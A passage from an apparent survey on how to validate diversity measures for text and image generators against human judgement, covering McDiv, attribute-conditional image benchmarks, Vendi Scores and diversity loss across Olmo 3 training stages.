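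### Controlling the diversity in advance

The method needs a *tester*, a person or model that writes a set of responses S to a prompt c. The tester follows a *diversity parameter* d, a setting that changes one aspect of variety. A measure m then scores each set without access to d, and its result in the test is a rank correlation over many sets:

$$\rho=\text{Spearman}\left(m(S_{c,d}),\,d\right)$$

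Tevet and Berant tested human ratings in the same way as the formulas, because nobody had established whether people could judge diversity reliably. They used three tasks: ending a short story, replying to a Reddit comment, and continuing a three-word opening from a film script.

In the *temperature test*, the testers were language models, including GPT-2, and d was the sampling temperature. The models generated sets of ten responses at 100 temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2, and the researchers scored 200 sets per task.

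In the *content test*, the testers were crowd workers, who each wrote five responses to a prompt, making the content and structure as different as possible. They then picked one of their five responses and reworded it five times without changing its meaning. The first set therefore had high content diversity and the second had low, while the wording varied in both. The researchers collected 100 sets of each kind per task.

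In both tests, ten other workers rated the diversity of each set from 1 to 5. The table shows the rank correlations with temperature and with content diversity. Distinct-n is an average over sequences of one to five words, and the Sentence-BERT score is based on the average similarity between embeddings.

| Test and task | Distinct-n | Sentence-BERT | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, story endings | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
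| Temperature, replies | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Temperature, openings | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Content, story endings | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Content, replies | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Content, openings | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.78 |

Distinct-n predicted the temperature better than people did. Tevet and Berant conclude that temperature mostly changes the surface of a text. For a story about a fire next door, most of the endings written at a temperature of 0.25 were "It was a fire". At 1.1, they included "They co-worker matter how bad the fire was", which adds new words to the set without giving the reader a new ending. As Stasaski and Hearst point out, the temperature test doesn't hold wording constant, so a low-diversity set may repeat both its words and its meaning. A measure can therefore do well on the test without detecting meaning.

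The content test reverses the ranking. For story endings, human ratings correlated with content diversity at 0.85, compared with 0.77 for Sentence-BERT and 0.57 for distinct-n.

These correlations are higher than they look. Because d has only two values in this test, even a measure that scored every high-diversity set above every low-diversity one would reach only √3/2, or about 0.87, assuming that it gave no two sets the same score. The correlation can be converted into the chance that a measure scores a random high-diversity set above a random low-diversity one:

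$$P=\frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{\rho}{0.87}\right)$$

For story endings, this gives 83% for distinct-n, 94% for Sentence-BERT and 99% for human ratings. For replies, the figures are 70%, 84% and 86%, so people did only slightly better than Sentence-BERT. The human figures use the average of ten ratings, and a single reader would do worse.

### McDiv and its harder subset

If the two kinds of set had equally varied wording, distinct-n's correlation in the content test would be near zero. The correlation was 0.57 for story endings, which shows that the control was imperfect. Workers used a wider range of words when writing five different endings than when rewording one.

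Tevet and Berant therefore built a larger benchmark, *McDiv*, with about 6,000 sets collected in the same way, and selected a harder subset of about 3,000 called *McDiv nuggets*. To make the subset, they sorted the sets by distinct-n, divided them into groups of 40, and drew equal numbers of high-diversity and low-diversity sets from each group. A group with 35 of one kind and 5 of the other could supply at most 5 of each.

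Within the subset, distinct-n has almost no correlation with content diversity. This results from how the subset was selected, so it isn't further evidence against distinct-n. The subset is useful for testing other measures because they can no longer score well by detecting varied wording. Sentence-BERT's correlation fell from 0.75 in the full benchmark to 0.63 in the subset for story endings, and from 0.68 to 0.53 for replies.

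On a random sample of the harder sets, human ratings had higher correlations than Sentence-BERT, with 0.78 against 0.68 for story endings, 0.70 against 0.60 for replies, and 0.84 against 0.75 for openings. Sentence-BERT dates from 2019, and newer embeddings may have narrowed the gap.

Balancing the sets by distinct-n doesn't remove clues that distinct-n fails to detect, such as the dramatic endings that complicated the Decan scores of Khoriaty and colleagues. The contrast between sets is also extreme, since a low-diversity set contains one idea and a high-diversity set contains up to five. A researcher comparing two aligned models may need to distinguish three ideas from four, and a good result on McDiv doesn't show that a measure can do this.

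### Asking people to rate a set

Tevet and Berant's main recommendation for collecting ratings is to ask people for one rating of the whole set, rather than have them rate the similarity of every pair and average the results, as an embedding measure does. For replies in the temperature test, whole-set ratings correlated with temperature at 0.81 and pair ratings at 0.74. With 200 sets and ten ratings of each, the whole-set version cost $360 and the pair version $1,120. To limit the cost, the pair version used sets of five responses instead of ten, which may explain part of the difference in accuracy.

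Sets should contain no more than ten responses. In pilot studies, graduate students found larger sets difficult to judge. The limit for long stories is probably lower, since the responses in these tests were about a sentence each.

In the pilots, people also gave low diversity ratings to varied sets of poor-quality responses. In the main study, workers therefore rated the quality of one response first and were then told to ignore quality when judging diversity. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) suggests that the same bias may explain why people rated one model's stories as less diverse than an automatic score indicated. Tevet and Berant also had workers write their own response before rating, to make sure they had read the prompt.

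Asking raters specifically about content made little difference. For story endings, the correlation was 0.84 with the specific question and 0.85 with the general one. Questions about form worked less well. For replies, ratings of form correlated at 0.56 with content diversity, although both kinds of set were supposed to vary equally in form. Some of this correlation may reflect real differences in wording, but raters also seem to have trouble separating form from content.

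When Tevet and Berant varied the amount of data, the results became stable at about 200 sets with ten ratings each. Most later studies have collected far less data.

To find out whether people also want the differences they see, researchers need to ask another question, such as how many of the five endings a writer would consider using.

### Comparing two sets

Raters can also compare two sets and choose the more diverse one, so they don't need to agree on what a 3 or a 4 means. When Tevet and Berant tried this with sets generated at different temperatures, people picked the higher-temperature set 88% to 90% of the time. The automatic measures did about as well, at 84% to 91%, so the experiment couldn't separate good measures from weaker ones.

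Pairwise choices can also be used to rank several datasets. *Measuring Diversity in Synthetic Datasets* (2025) had three people compare datasets generated at different temperatures, then ranked the datasets by the share of comparisons each one won. In some datasets, many texts began identically. People tended to ignore the shared openings and judge the rest, but the openings affected the automatic score being tested.

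Presentation order affects comparisons, especially when a language model makes them. When *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* asked GPT-4o to choose the more diverse of two sets, the model chose the second set 87% of the time, even though the order was random. The paper then had GPT-4o score each set separately from 1 to 5 and compared the average scores over five runs.

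*Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) used expert comparisons to check measures on longer texts. In the systems it studied, several language-model agents discussed a topic and wrote a research proposal. Five doctoral students in AI each compared 100 pairs of proposal sets without knowing which system had written them, answering "Which proposal set exhibits greater diversity of research ideas?" They also confirmed that the proposals were coherent, plausible and on topic, which reduces the influence of quality on their judgements.

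The Vendi Score matched the majority choice in 87% of comparisons, mean pairwise cosine distance in 81%, and a score based on each proposal's similarity to the average embedding in 82%. The last two results are nearly redundant, because the two formulas rank sets of equal size in the same order if the embeddings have length one.

If the 100 comparisons were independent, an approximate 95% interval would run from 79% to 92% for the Vendi Score and from 72% to 87% for mean distance. The real uncertainty is probably larger because each topic supplied 25 of the comparisons. The study supports using any of these scores to compare sets of proposals, but it is weak evidence that the Vendi Score is the best of them.

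### Sorting outputs into clusters

Raters can instead group outputs that express the same idea, much as NoveltyBench and language-model judges do, and the number of groups becomes the human measure of diversity. This takes longer than rating, but the result is easier to check.

Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, tested three measures in this way on creative scientific hypotheses, such as explanations for why the stars might be disappearing from the sky one by one. They drew 20 answers for each combination of two questions and five ways of producing the answers, which gave ten batches. Three annotators, who didn't know where the answers came from, independently grouped each batch by hypothesis into as many clusters as they needed.

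The table shows averages over the two questions. The "one model" was GPT-5.4, and the "several models" were ten open-weight models writing as various characters.

| Source of the answers | Clusters made by people | Vendi Score | Distinct bigrams |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 7.50 | 6.06 | 0.90 |
| People given ideas by one model | 7.67 | 5.72 | 0.86 |
| People given ideas by several models | 8.50 | 6.62 | 0.89 |
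| One model alone | 1.83 | 1.82 | 0.44 |
| Several models alone | 7.17 | 5.46 | 0.91 |

Across the ten batches, the Vendi Score and a score based on average distance between embeddings each had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the average number of clusters. The correlation for distinct bigrams was 0.39.

Ten batches are too few to estimate these correlations precisely. An approximate 95% interval for a correlation r from n observations comes from Fisher's transformation:

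$$z=\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r},\qquad z\pm\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

For r = 0.92, z is 1.59. With n = 10, the margin is 1.96/√7, or 0.74, so z could lie between 0.85 and 2.33. Converting these limits back into correlations gives an interval from 0.69 to 0.98, so the true agreement could be anything from fairly good to almost perfect. If the same correlation came from 200 batches, the interval would run from 0.90 to 0.94.

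For distinct bigrams, the interval is −0.32 to 0.82, which overlaps the Vendi Score's. The size of the gap between the two measures is very uncertain, but the overlap doesn't prove that they are equally good, especially as both were computed on the same batches. The formula also assumes that the batches are independent, although they come from only two questions.

The single model's answers were far less varied than the rest, and a difference that easy to detect can inflate a correlation. If its two batches ranked lowest on every measure, the rank correlation with the human counts across the other eight would be about 0.84 for the Vendi Score and −0.20 for distinct bigrams. The Vendi Score would still track the smaller differences, while distinct bigrams would detect only the single model's much lower variety. With only eight batches, the 0.84 is imprecise, with an interval from 0.33 to 0.97.

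The annotators' cluster counts had an average pairwise correlation of 0.81. Two annotators could each make seven clusters but group the answers differently, so a fuller check would also compare which answers they put together.

### Why the results cannot be ranked

The table shows why choosing the measure with the highest published figure would be a mistake.

| Study | Texts | What differed between sets | Standard of comparison | Result |
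|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tevet and Berant | One-sentence story endings | Different ideas or one idea reworded | The instruction given to the writer | Sentence-BERT: correlation of 0.77 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Short hypotheses | Who or what wrote them | Average cluster count from three people | Vendi Score: correlation of 0.92 |
| Chen and colleagues | Research proposals | How the agents worked together | Majority choice of five experts | Vendi Score: 87% agreement |
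| *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* | Sentences about everyday situations | Paraphrases and nonsense | Ratings by GPT-4o | Vendi Score: 81% agreement |

Correlation and pairwise agreement have different scales. Guessing gives a correlation of zero but 50% agreement on pairs, and the maximum correlation on the content test is about 0.87. Sentence-BERT's correlation of 0.77 corresponds to choosing correctly in 94% of random pairs, so it isn't a worse result than 87% agreement.

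Converting everything to one scale wouldn't be enough, because the contrasts also differ in difficulty. Suppose a measure picks the more diverse set 95% of the time when the difference is large and 65% of the time when it is small. Its accuracy would be 89% in a study where 80% of the pairs have large differences, but 71% in a study where only 20% do.

How well a measure performs also depends on the texts. On the content test, the same Sentence-BERT model scored 0.77 for story endings and 0.59 for replies. Jain and colleagues found that correlations between an embedding measure and human labels ranged from 0.43 to 0.82 depending on the task. Experts who read proposals for their research ideas may notice differences that crowd workers would miss. Measures can therefore be ranked fairly only when they score the same sets and are compared with the same human judgements.

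### Rules for a fair test

Researchers should choose the formula, embedding model and any cut-off on one group of prompts and report results on another. Decan's results on McDiv lack this safeguard. All the sets for a prompt should stay in the same group. In McDiv, the reworded sentences in a low-diversity set come from the high-diversity set for the same prompt, so separating the two would leak information.

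Many McDiv results report accuracy at the best possible cut-off, which slightly overstates performance because the cut-off is chosen on the test data. In a sample of the harder story endings, distinct-n correlated at only 0.04 with content diversity, but its best cut-off still classified 57% of the sets correctly.

A test should contain sets that differ only slightly and sets that look varied for the wrong reasons. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* included both kinds. The researchers started with four different sentences and replaced some with paraphrases of others, leaving two or three distinct ideas. They also made nonsensical sets, including some with the words in random order.

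On sets written by GPT-4-turbo, Self-BLEU agreed with GPT-4o's ratings for 74% of pairs of sensible sets but only 28% of pairs of low-quality sets, which is worse than guessing. A Vendi Score based on embeddings agreed for 80% and 81%, respectively. However, people checked GPT-4o's ratings only on sensible sets, so nobody has confirmed that readers would rank the nonsensical ones the same way.

A test of an automatic judge should also include comparisons with different right answers. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) compared a language-model judge with people on 18 prompts, each with outputs from a baseline model and from a model trained for diversity. People favoured the model trained for diversity on 17 prompts and were evenly split on the other. A judge that always chose that model, whatever the outputs, would have agreed with them almost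 perfectly.

Studies should report human agreement as a ceiling, because a measure can't be expected to match people much better than they match one another. *Breaking Homogeneity* (2026) presents this well, although it concerns the originality of single answers. A language-model judge had an agreement score of 0.47 with the average of two human raters, and the results table lists the raters' agreement with each other, 0.63, as a "human ceiling".

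The ceiling depends on how many people the researchers average. If k raters have an average correlation of r with one another, a perfect measure would have an expected correlation with their average of

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}}$$

With three annotators and r = 0.81, as in Nguyen and colleagues' study, the expected ceiling is 0.96. Their embedding-distance score reached 0.98 on the same type of correlation, slightly above that ceiling, as can easily happen with ten batches. Those data therefore couldn't show whether any other measure is better.

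Using a language model as the judge in place of people adds another source of error. GPT-4o agreed with the average human annotator on 80.6% of 70 pairs of sets. The five annotators agreed only moderately with one another, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.45, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If a measure agreed with GPT-4o 81% of the time, GPT-4o agreed with a person 81% of the time, and the two kinds of disagreement were unrelated, the measure would agree with the person only about 69% of the time (0.81² + 0.19²).

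Before relying on a measure to compare stories or essays, researchers should have people rate the diversity of sets of texts of that length from the models in question. They should repeat this check when they change the embedding model or judge that the measure uses. The temperature test used outputs from GPT-2 and a similarly old model, and McDiv consists of short texts by crowd workers. Current models rarely produce the broken sentences that older ones wrote at high temperatures. They more often repeat the same idea in fluent, varied prose over several paragraphs. Nguyen and colleagues' study is closer to present use, but its answers were only a sentence long.

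## Testing image measures against human judgement

Tevet and Berant tested text measures on sets whose variety they had fixed in advance. This is easier with pictures, because a researcher who wants roses in eight colours can name the colours in the prompts. A team mostly at Google DeepMind took this approach in *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (November 2025). They first tested how to ask people about variety, then used the answers to compare five image generators and check the Vendi Score.

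### Choosing the question

The team built a *golden set*, a collection of pictures with intended answers, from ten pairs of a concept and an attribute. For flowers and colour, Imagen 3 drew three sets of eight pictures:

- **Colour varies:** a rose in eight colours.
- **Species varies:** eight kinds of flower, all red.
- **Both vary:** eight kinds of flower, each in a different colour.

Colour is the attribute of interest, so the first and third sets should count as equally diverse, and both as more diverse than the all-red set. (The paper describes the wrong two sets as tied, apparently by mistake.) Human experts compared two sets side by side and chose the left one, the right one, "equally diverse" or "unable to answer".

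When the question gave only the category, such as "flower", the experts matched the intended answer 30.0% of the time for sets of four pictures and 26.7% for sets of eight. Naming the attribute raised this to 82.5% and 53.3%. In a third version, the experts first counted the different values of the attribute in each set, and accuracy for sets of eight rose to 77.9%. Counting seems to help most when there are too many pictures to compare at a glance.

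The team describes the results without a named attribute as chance level, but the raters may have been correctly judging a different kind of variety. Suppose a rater sees only the word "flower" and considers everything that varies. She would choose the set with both kinds of variety over the all-red set, which matches the intended answer, but she would also choose it over the roses, where the intended answer is a tie. Between the roses and the all-red flowers, she might reasonably choose the all-red flowers because they include eight species. If she does, and the three comparisons are equally common, she matches the intended answer one time in three.

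The experiment therefore shows that raters don't guess which attribute a researcher has in mind, but not that they can't judge overall variety. Testing that would require an answer key for overall variety, which is hard to write because someone has to decide whether eight species differ more than eight colours.

Even when the attribute is named, the intended answers depend on what the prompts asked for, which the pictures may not show. For one supposedly diverse set of chairs, every annotator counted only three or four kinds, because the materials looked alike. The list of materials for drinking vessels includes both porcelain and ceramic, and both metal and stainless steel, so a careful rater might count six materials where the researchers intended eight.

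Counting also defines diversity as the number of different values, regardless of how evenly the images are spread across them. If one set has seven green apples and one red, and another has four of each, both contain two colours. A rater who follows the counts would call them equally diverse, but their effective numbers of colours are about 1.5 and 2. A measure that responds to evenness would score the second set higher, and this would not raise its agreement with the human answers.

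The final answers correlated strongly with the counts (0.88). Because raters were told to base their answers on the counts, this figure partly measures how well they followed instructions.

### Comparing five generators

For the main study, a language model proposed everyday concepts, each paired with one attribute, such as the colour of an apple, the species of a tree or the material of a coffee cup. The researchers removed five pairs that seemed ambiguous, which left 86. They had told the model to leave out anything involving people, so the results don't cover variety in gender, ethnicity or faces.

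The generators, all now old, were Imagen 3, Imagen 2.5, Muse 2.2, DALL-E 3 and Flux 1.1. Each generated 20 images per prompt, which the team randomly combined into ten sets of eight. Raters compared sets from every pair of generators, using the template that asks for counts. Including pilot tests, the study collected 24,591 annotations from 20 people. Comparisons with the final template took an average of 32 seconds.

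The design as described implies more data than this. Ten pairs of generators, 86 concepts, ten comparisons per concept and five raters per comparison would give 43,000 annotations, so many comparisons must have had fewer sets or raters than described.

Raters agreed closely, with Krippendorff's alpha above 0.8 for every pair of generators, compared with 0.67 when Jain and colleagues asked people whether two texts differed. Counting colours or materials is probably easier than deciding whether two stories are meaningfully different, so raters are more likely to agree.

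The team took the raters' most common answer to each comparison, then combined the comparisons for each concept into a single result. Combining them matters because the ten sets were not independent. Two random sets of eight from the same 20 pictures share about three pictures on average, so treating every comparison as separate evidence would have exaggerated the certainty.

To test whether one generator was more diverse than another, the team counted the concepts that each one won and applied a two-sided binomial test. If two generators are equally diverse, each should win about half of the concepts that have a winner. For n such concepts, the probability of a result at least as lopsided as w wins for the leading generator is

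$$p=2\sum_{k=w}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^n$$

A result counts as significant if p is below 0.05. With 86 concepts and no ties, a generator needs at least 53 wins, or 62%. With 24 concepts, it needs 18, or 75%. This explains why the results stayed the same when the researchers randomly cut the set to 74 concepts, but smaller sets showed fewer significant differences.

Imagen 3 and Flux 1.1 ranked highest for diversity, and no generator was significantly more diverse than either. DALL-E 3 was significantly more diverse than Imagen 2.5 but not than any other generator. The test ignores the size of each win, so it shows how consistently one generator is more diverse than another but not by how much.

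Imagen 3 was more diverse than Imagen 2.5 and Muse 2.2, but all three scored about 0.959 out of 1 on an automatic measure of how well a picture matches its prompt. Ignoring the prompt therefore doesn't seem to explain the differences in diversity.

### How well the Vendi Scores agreed

The researchers computed Vendi Scores for the same sets with several embeddings and checked how often the higher score went to the set people had chosen. They left out comparisons that people had called a tie, so random guessing would be right half the time.

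The scores agreed with people about 65% of the time, with no significant difference between embeddings. Where the counts for the two sets differed by more than four, accuracy rose to about 80%. These easier comparisons made up about 24% of the data. If that is also their share of the untied comparisons, accuracy on the rest was only about 60%:

$$\frac{0.65-0.24\times0.80}{0.76}\approx0.60$$

Most differences between these generators were of the harder kind, and for those a Vendi Score is only slightly better than a coin toss.

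Leaving out ties also makes the scores look more useful than they would be in practice. Two Vendi Scores are almost never equal, so the measure almost never produces a tie. If people called 30% of comparisons a tie and the scores matched their judgement on 65% of the rest, the scores would match human judgement on only about 46% of all comparisons.

The researchers also tested whether a small gap between scores indicates a tie. They calculated the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the probability that a tied pair has a smaller gap than an untied one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Every embedding scored below 0.6, so two similar Vendi Scores aren't reliable evidence that people would see equal variety.

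The DeepMind team tested embeddings that take a text prompt as well as an image, to see whether naming the attribute in the prompt helped. They compared questions such as "What is the [attribute] of the [object]?" with a control question, "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" The relevant questions gave no consistent advantage, which suggests that the embeddings mostly reflected the picture and ignored the text.

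This result applies to the embeddings tested, mainly from PaLI and CLIP, which were not trained to compare images in a named respect. TPIPS was trained to do this, and in October 2026 Khanuja and colleagues used a Vendi Score based on it as their main measure. Scoring the DeepMind sets with TPIPS would show whether that training closes the gap.

Inception did poorly on the golden set, where species can vary while colour stays the same, but was among the best embeddings on the easier comparisons between generators. The researchers suggest that real generators that lack variety often draw nearly the same picture again and again. Colour, shape and background then all repeat, so a measure of overall similarity detects the problem without isolating the attribute. Such a measure would be a poor choice for testing a generator that always draws a red apple but keeps changing the table.

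*GeoDiv* (2026) also suggests that a general Vendi Score captures some attributes better than others. The score correlated moderately with variety in the main object's appearance, but only weakly with variety in background, apparent wealth or state of repair. The comparison scores came from a model answering questions about each picture, so this result does not test the Vendi Score against human judgement.

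Vendi Scores were better at ranking generators than at judging individual sets. None of the embeddings reversed a significant result from the human ratings, though they showed additional differences. The two analyses used different statistical tests, and the test for Vendi Scores takes the size of each difference into account, so it may find more differences even if the scores are no more sensitive than people.

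The researchers also tried Gemini models as judges, with instructions to count the values of the attribute and ignore everything else. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the intended answers in the golden set more often than the human raters did. Unlike a Vendi Score, a judge can rate two sets as equally diverse. But the golden set covers only ten pairs of concept and attribute, with differences written into the prompts, so a high score on it doesn't show that the judge would agree with people on the subtler differences between real generators.

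### Studies that asked other questions

Smaller studies have asked about overall variety, faces, or similarity to real photographs. Their results support different uses of a measure.

**Which grid has higher variety?** *It's Never Too Late* describes a method that adjusts a generator's starting noise until its pictures differ more. Participants saw two grids of four pictures for the same prompt and answered "which grid of images has higher variety?" The study used 80 prompts that each named a single object and collected ten answers per pairing. The adjusted sets won on 85% to 90% of prompts against ordinary samples. They also beat an earlier method that searches a large pool of candidates for varied pictures:

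| Generator | DINO distance, earlier method | DINO distance, adjusted noise | Win rate for adjusted noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixArt-α | 0.520 | 0.731 | 78% |
| SANA-Sprint | 0.695 | 0.752 | 66% |
| SDXL-Turbo | 0.667 | 0.808 | 91% |

The smallest gap in DINO distance goes with the lowest win rate, but the largest gap doesn't go with the highest. The results support using DINO distance as a sign that viewers will notice more variety of some kind. But they cover only three generators and no named attribute, so they can't show how large a gap has to be for viewers to notice it, or what viewers noticed.

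In the same study, people saw more variety in image sets optimised for the Vendi Score, or for another score of the whole set, than in sets optimised for average DINO distance. The paper offers a plausible explanation, which is that a single very different picture can raise an average distance but not a score for the whole set.

The published settings may have favoured the Vendi Score. Optimisation for DINO distance stopped when the distance reached 0.9. Optimisation for the Vendi Score was set to stop at about 8, four times its starting value, but a set of four pictures can't score above 4, so those runs continued to the iteration limit. The extra optimisation could account for some of the preference.

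*WorldBench* (2026) asked a similar question about whole datasets. Raters compared two panels of 100 images each, taken from datasets used to test multimodal models, and chose the more visually diverse panel. The researchers first removed exact duplicates so that reused images wouldn't put a dataset at a disadvantage. This format can validate a measure for comparing large image datasets, but removing duplicates from a generator's output sets would hide the repetition that matters most.

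In *Resolving the Identity Crisis in Text-to-Image Generation*, Borse, Farhadzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested measures of face similarity on pictures of groups. They showed 25 participants 22 pairs of images, one from a standard generator and one from a version trained to draw distinct faces, and asked which image had less similar faces. The participants' choices had a correlation of 0.91 with the average similarity between face embeddings, and of 1.0 with a score that checks whether any two faces in an image are more similar than a set threshold.

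A perfect correlation with a pass-or-fail score suggests that the pairs were easy. If the researchers scored each image separately, every image that people chose must have passed the check and every other image must have failed. Yet the standard generator passed 48% of the time on the full set of test prompts, so 22 typical images from it would be very unlikely to all fail. The study therefore supports using face embeddings to detect obvious duplicates, but leaves open how well they handle faces that merely look related.

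It also concerns variety within one image. Ten group portraits could each show five distinct people, but the same five every time. To validate a face measure for output sets, researchers would have to ask people about faces across several pictures.

*Improving Geo-diversity of Generated Images with Contextualized Vendi Score Guidance* (Askari Hemmat, Hall and colleagues, 2024) uses the Vendi Score to steer an image generator, pushing each new picture away from earlier ones while keeping it close to a few real photographs. People in five countries saw real pictures of an object alongside generated sets and judged which generated set was closer to the real pictures in diversity. The study collected 900 annotations, covering 1,200 generated images and 600 real ones.

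Participants chose the steered generator 1.44 times as often as the original, which is 59% of the time if every annotation named a winner. Its highest win rate was 72.6% for any one object and 61.4% for any one region. Chance probably inflates these two rates, because each is the highest of several.

This question has raters compare generated variety with a target, which is closer to what many users need than judging which set varies more. But the real photographs also show raters what realistic pictures look like, and some may have chosen the set that looked more real. The result supports the combined method, including its use of real photographs, and can't be credited to the Vendi Score alone. Askari Hemmat and colleagues call the study preliminary and warn that a different layout could change the outcome.

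Other checks don't involve judgements of variety. Rassin and colleagues found that GPT-4o's labels matched people's about 90% of the time, but they were testing labels for single pictures. People might agree with every label and still think the set with the lower entropy score is more varied.

None of these studies tested whether people wanted the extra variety. *It's Never Too Late* reports its results as "preference" win rates, but participants were asked to choose the grid with more variety, and they might have preferred to use the other one.

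### A protocol for a new study

A new study could keep the DeepMind template and add a question about what people want. The numbers below are for a study that compares two generators and checks one or more automatic measures on the same pictures.

| Item | Number | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Concept-attribute pairs | 120 | If a fifth of them are ties, 96 remain. A generator that truly wins 65% of those would reach significance about 80% of the time |
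| Pictures per generator and pair | 24, in three separate sets of eight | No picture appears in two sets |
| Raters per comparison | 5, from a pool of at least 20 | Enough for a majority and an estimate of agreement |
| Main ratings | 1,800 | 120 pairs × 3 comparisons × 5 raters, or about 16 hours at 32 seconds each |
| Control comparisons | 20 | They check whether raters judge the named attribute and ignore the rest |
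| Ratings of wanted variety | 600 | 120 pairs × 1 comparison × 5 different raters |

Each main question should name the attribute and ask for a count before the verdict. Raters should also say how many of the eight pictures show the most common value, which separates seven green apples and one red from an even split. The software should randomise which generator appears on the left and hide the generators' names from people and automatic judges alike. (The published instruction for Gemini has a space for the name of the model behind each set.)

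The controls should contrast the named attribute with other differences, as the roses and the red flowers do. Three people should label each picture separately before the controls are used, to confirm that the intended differences are visible. Raters should have specialist knowledge when an attribute requires it, as architectural style does. In the golden set, people and Gemini disagreed mainly on building style, and the researchers suspect that judging it depends heavily on a rater's cultural background.

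The second group of raters should see a task instead of an attribute, such as "You need one picture of an apple for a children's book. Which set would you rather choose from?" They should also be able to reject both sets. If their choices don't follow the counts, the generator may be varying something that users don't care about, or the more varied set may contain worse pictures. Asking raters for a short reason would help distinguish these two explanations.

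To test an automatic measure, researchers can use 40 of the concept-attribute pairs to choose the embedding and any cut-off, and the other 80 to measure accuracy. Those 80 provide 240 comparisons, or about 192 without ties. An accuracy of 65% would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points, or slightly more because comparisons for the same concept are related. Resampling whole concepts accounts for this, so it gives a more realistic interval than resampling individual comparisons.

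The results should include accuracy for small, medium and large differences in the counts, along with the share of ties and how well the measure detects them. Someone choosing between two similar generators needs the accuracy for small differences.

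## Deciding what the scores show about alignment training

A diversity score can fall after alignment training because the model makes fewer mistakes, gives fewer kinds of good answer, or writes everything in the same style. Evaluators need more than one measure to tell these causes apart, and a point of comparison to judge whether the remaining variety is low.

### One base model, three training routes

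The developers of Olmo 3 released the model as it stood after each stage of training, so Karouzos and colleagues could measure where variety disappears. They tested 13 versions, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks. Most tasks had about 500 prompts, and each version gave 16 outputs per prompt. Besides the base model, the versions come from three training routes:

- **Think** (three versions): SFT on about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two other models, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with checkable rewards.
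- **Instruct** (three versions): the same three stages, but with answers from a wider range of sources and no reasoning traces. Its SFT starts from the Think model as it stood after SFT.
- **RL-Zero** (six versions): reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model, with different rewards for different versions.

The table shows how much each stage changed the mean embedding distance, as a percentage of the base model's distance, averaged over the tasks.

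| Stage | Think | Instruct | RL-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | −62 | −38 | Not used |
| DPO | −4 | −23 | Not used |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 | −7 |
| Left at the end | 38 | 34 | 93 |

Studying only the Think route would suggest that SFT caused nearly all of the loss, but on the Instruct route DPO looks almost as important as SFT. Part of the difference arises because Think had only 38 points left to lose when DPO began. But DPO also removed a larger share of the remaining points in Instruct (about 37%) than in Think (about 11%).

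The Instruct figure for SFT is easy to misread because it compares the model with the base model, although training started from the Think model. The Think model was already down to 38% of the base distance, and this round of SFT made the outputs more varied, raising the figure to 62%. Karouzos and colleagues think the wider range of sources is the likely reason. That is plausible, but the two datasets also differ in their tasks and in whether they include reasoning, so the study can't isolate the effect of the number of sources. A direct test would train copies of one model on the same prompts, with answers from two, four or eight other models.

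RL-Zero kept nearly all of its variety on average, but it also improved much less. Its versions solved 50% to 61% of grade-school mathematics problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. A language-model judge preferred its stories to the base model's only about half the time. RL-Zero may therefore have kept its variety because the training hardly changed the model. On Alpaca, a set of general instructions, however, three of the six RL-Zero versions kept only 49% to 56% of the base model's distance.

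### When wording, embeddings and entailment disagree

Think's stories gained variety in wording while losing it in embedding distance, and Instruct's did much the same.

| Measure on story prompts | Base | Think | Instruct | RL-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of wording (EAD) | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.29–0.40 |
| Mean embedding distance | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.52–0.55 |
| Entailment score | n/a | 1.12 | 1.02 | 1.15 |
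| Judge prefers its story to the base model's | n/a | Over 97% | Over 97% | About 50% |

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the aligned models express similar content in more varied language. The embedding result supports the claim about content. The claim about language is less certain, because EAD pools the phrases from all 16 stories, so it also falls when a single story repeats itself. Base models tend to get stuck in loops, which would explain why both the base model and RL-Zero score so low. The rise to 0.80 could then mean that each story stopped repeating itself, not that the stories became more different from one another. Calculating EAD separately for each story would show which explanation is right.

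The entailment score is a variant of Stasaski and Hearst's. A score near 0 means the outputs entail one another, 1 is neutral, and anything higher means contradictions outweigh entailments. Karouzos and colleagues take the scores above 1 as a sign that the stories are still logically distinct. However, the program compares sentences by position, matching the first sentence of one story with the first sentence of another, and so on. If one story begins "The king was dead" and another "The king woke early", the classifier could label this pair a contradiction even if both stories have the same plot.

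The entailment score is more useful on PRISM, a collection of conversations that includes contested topics. Instruct and Think had almost the same embedding distance there (0.090 and 0.091), but Instruct's entailment score fell below 1 while Think's stayed above it. This suggests that Instruct's answers agree with one another more than Think's do, a difference that the embedding distance doesn't show.

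Karouzos and colleagues also made the Think models answer without reasoning first, to find out whether the reasoning itself was making the answers alike. They report that this didn't restore diversity and conclude that the loss is in the model's weights. Their own results are less uniform than that. On three summarisation tasks, the final Think model's embedding distance rose substantially:

| Texts summarised | Base | Think | Think without reasoning |
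|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts (TL;DR) | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 |
| CNN/Daily Mail articles | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 |
| BBC articles (XSum) | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 |

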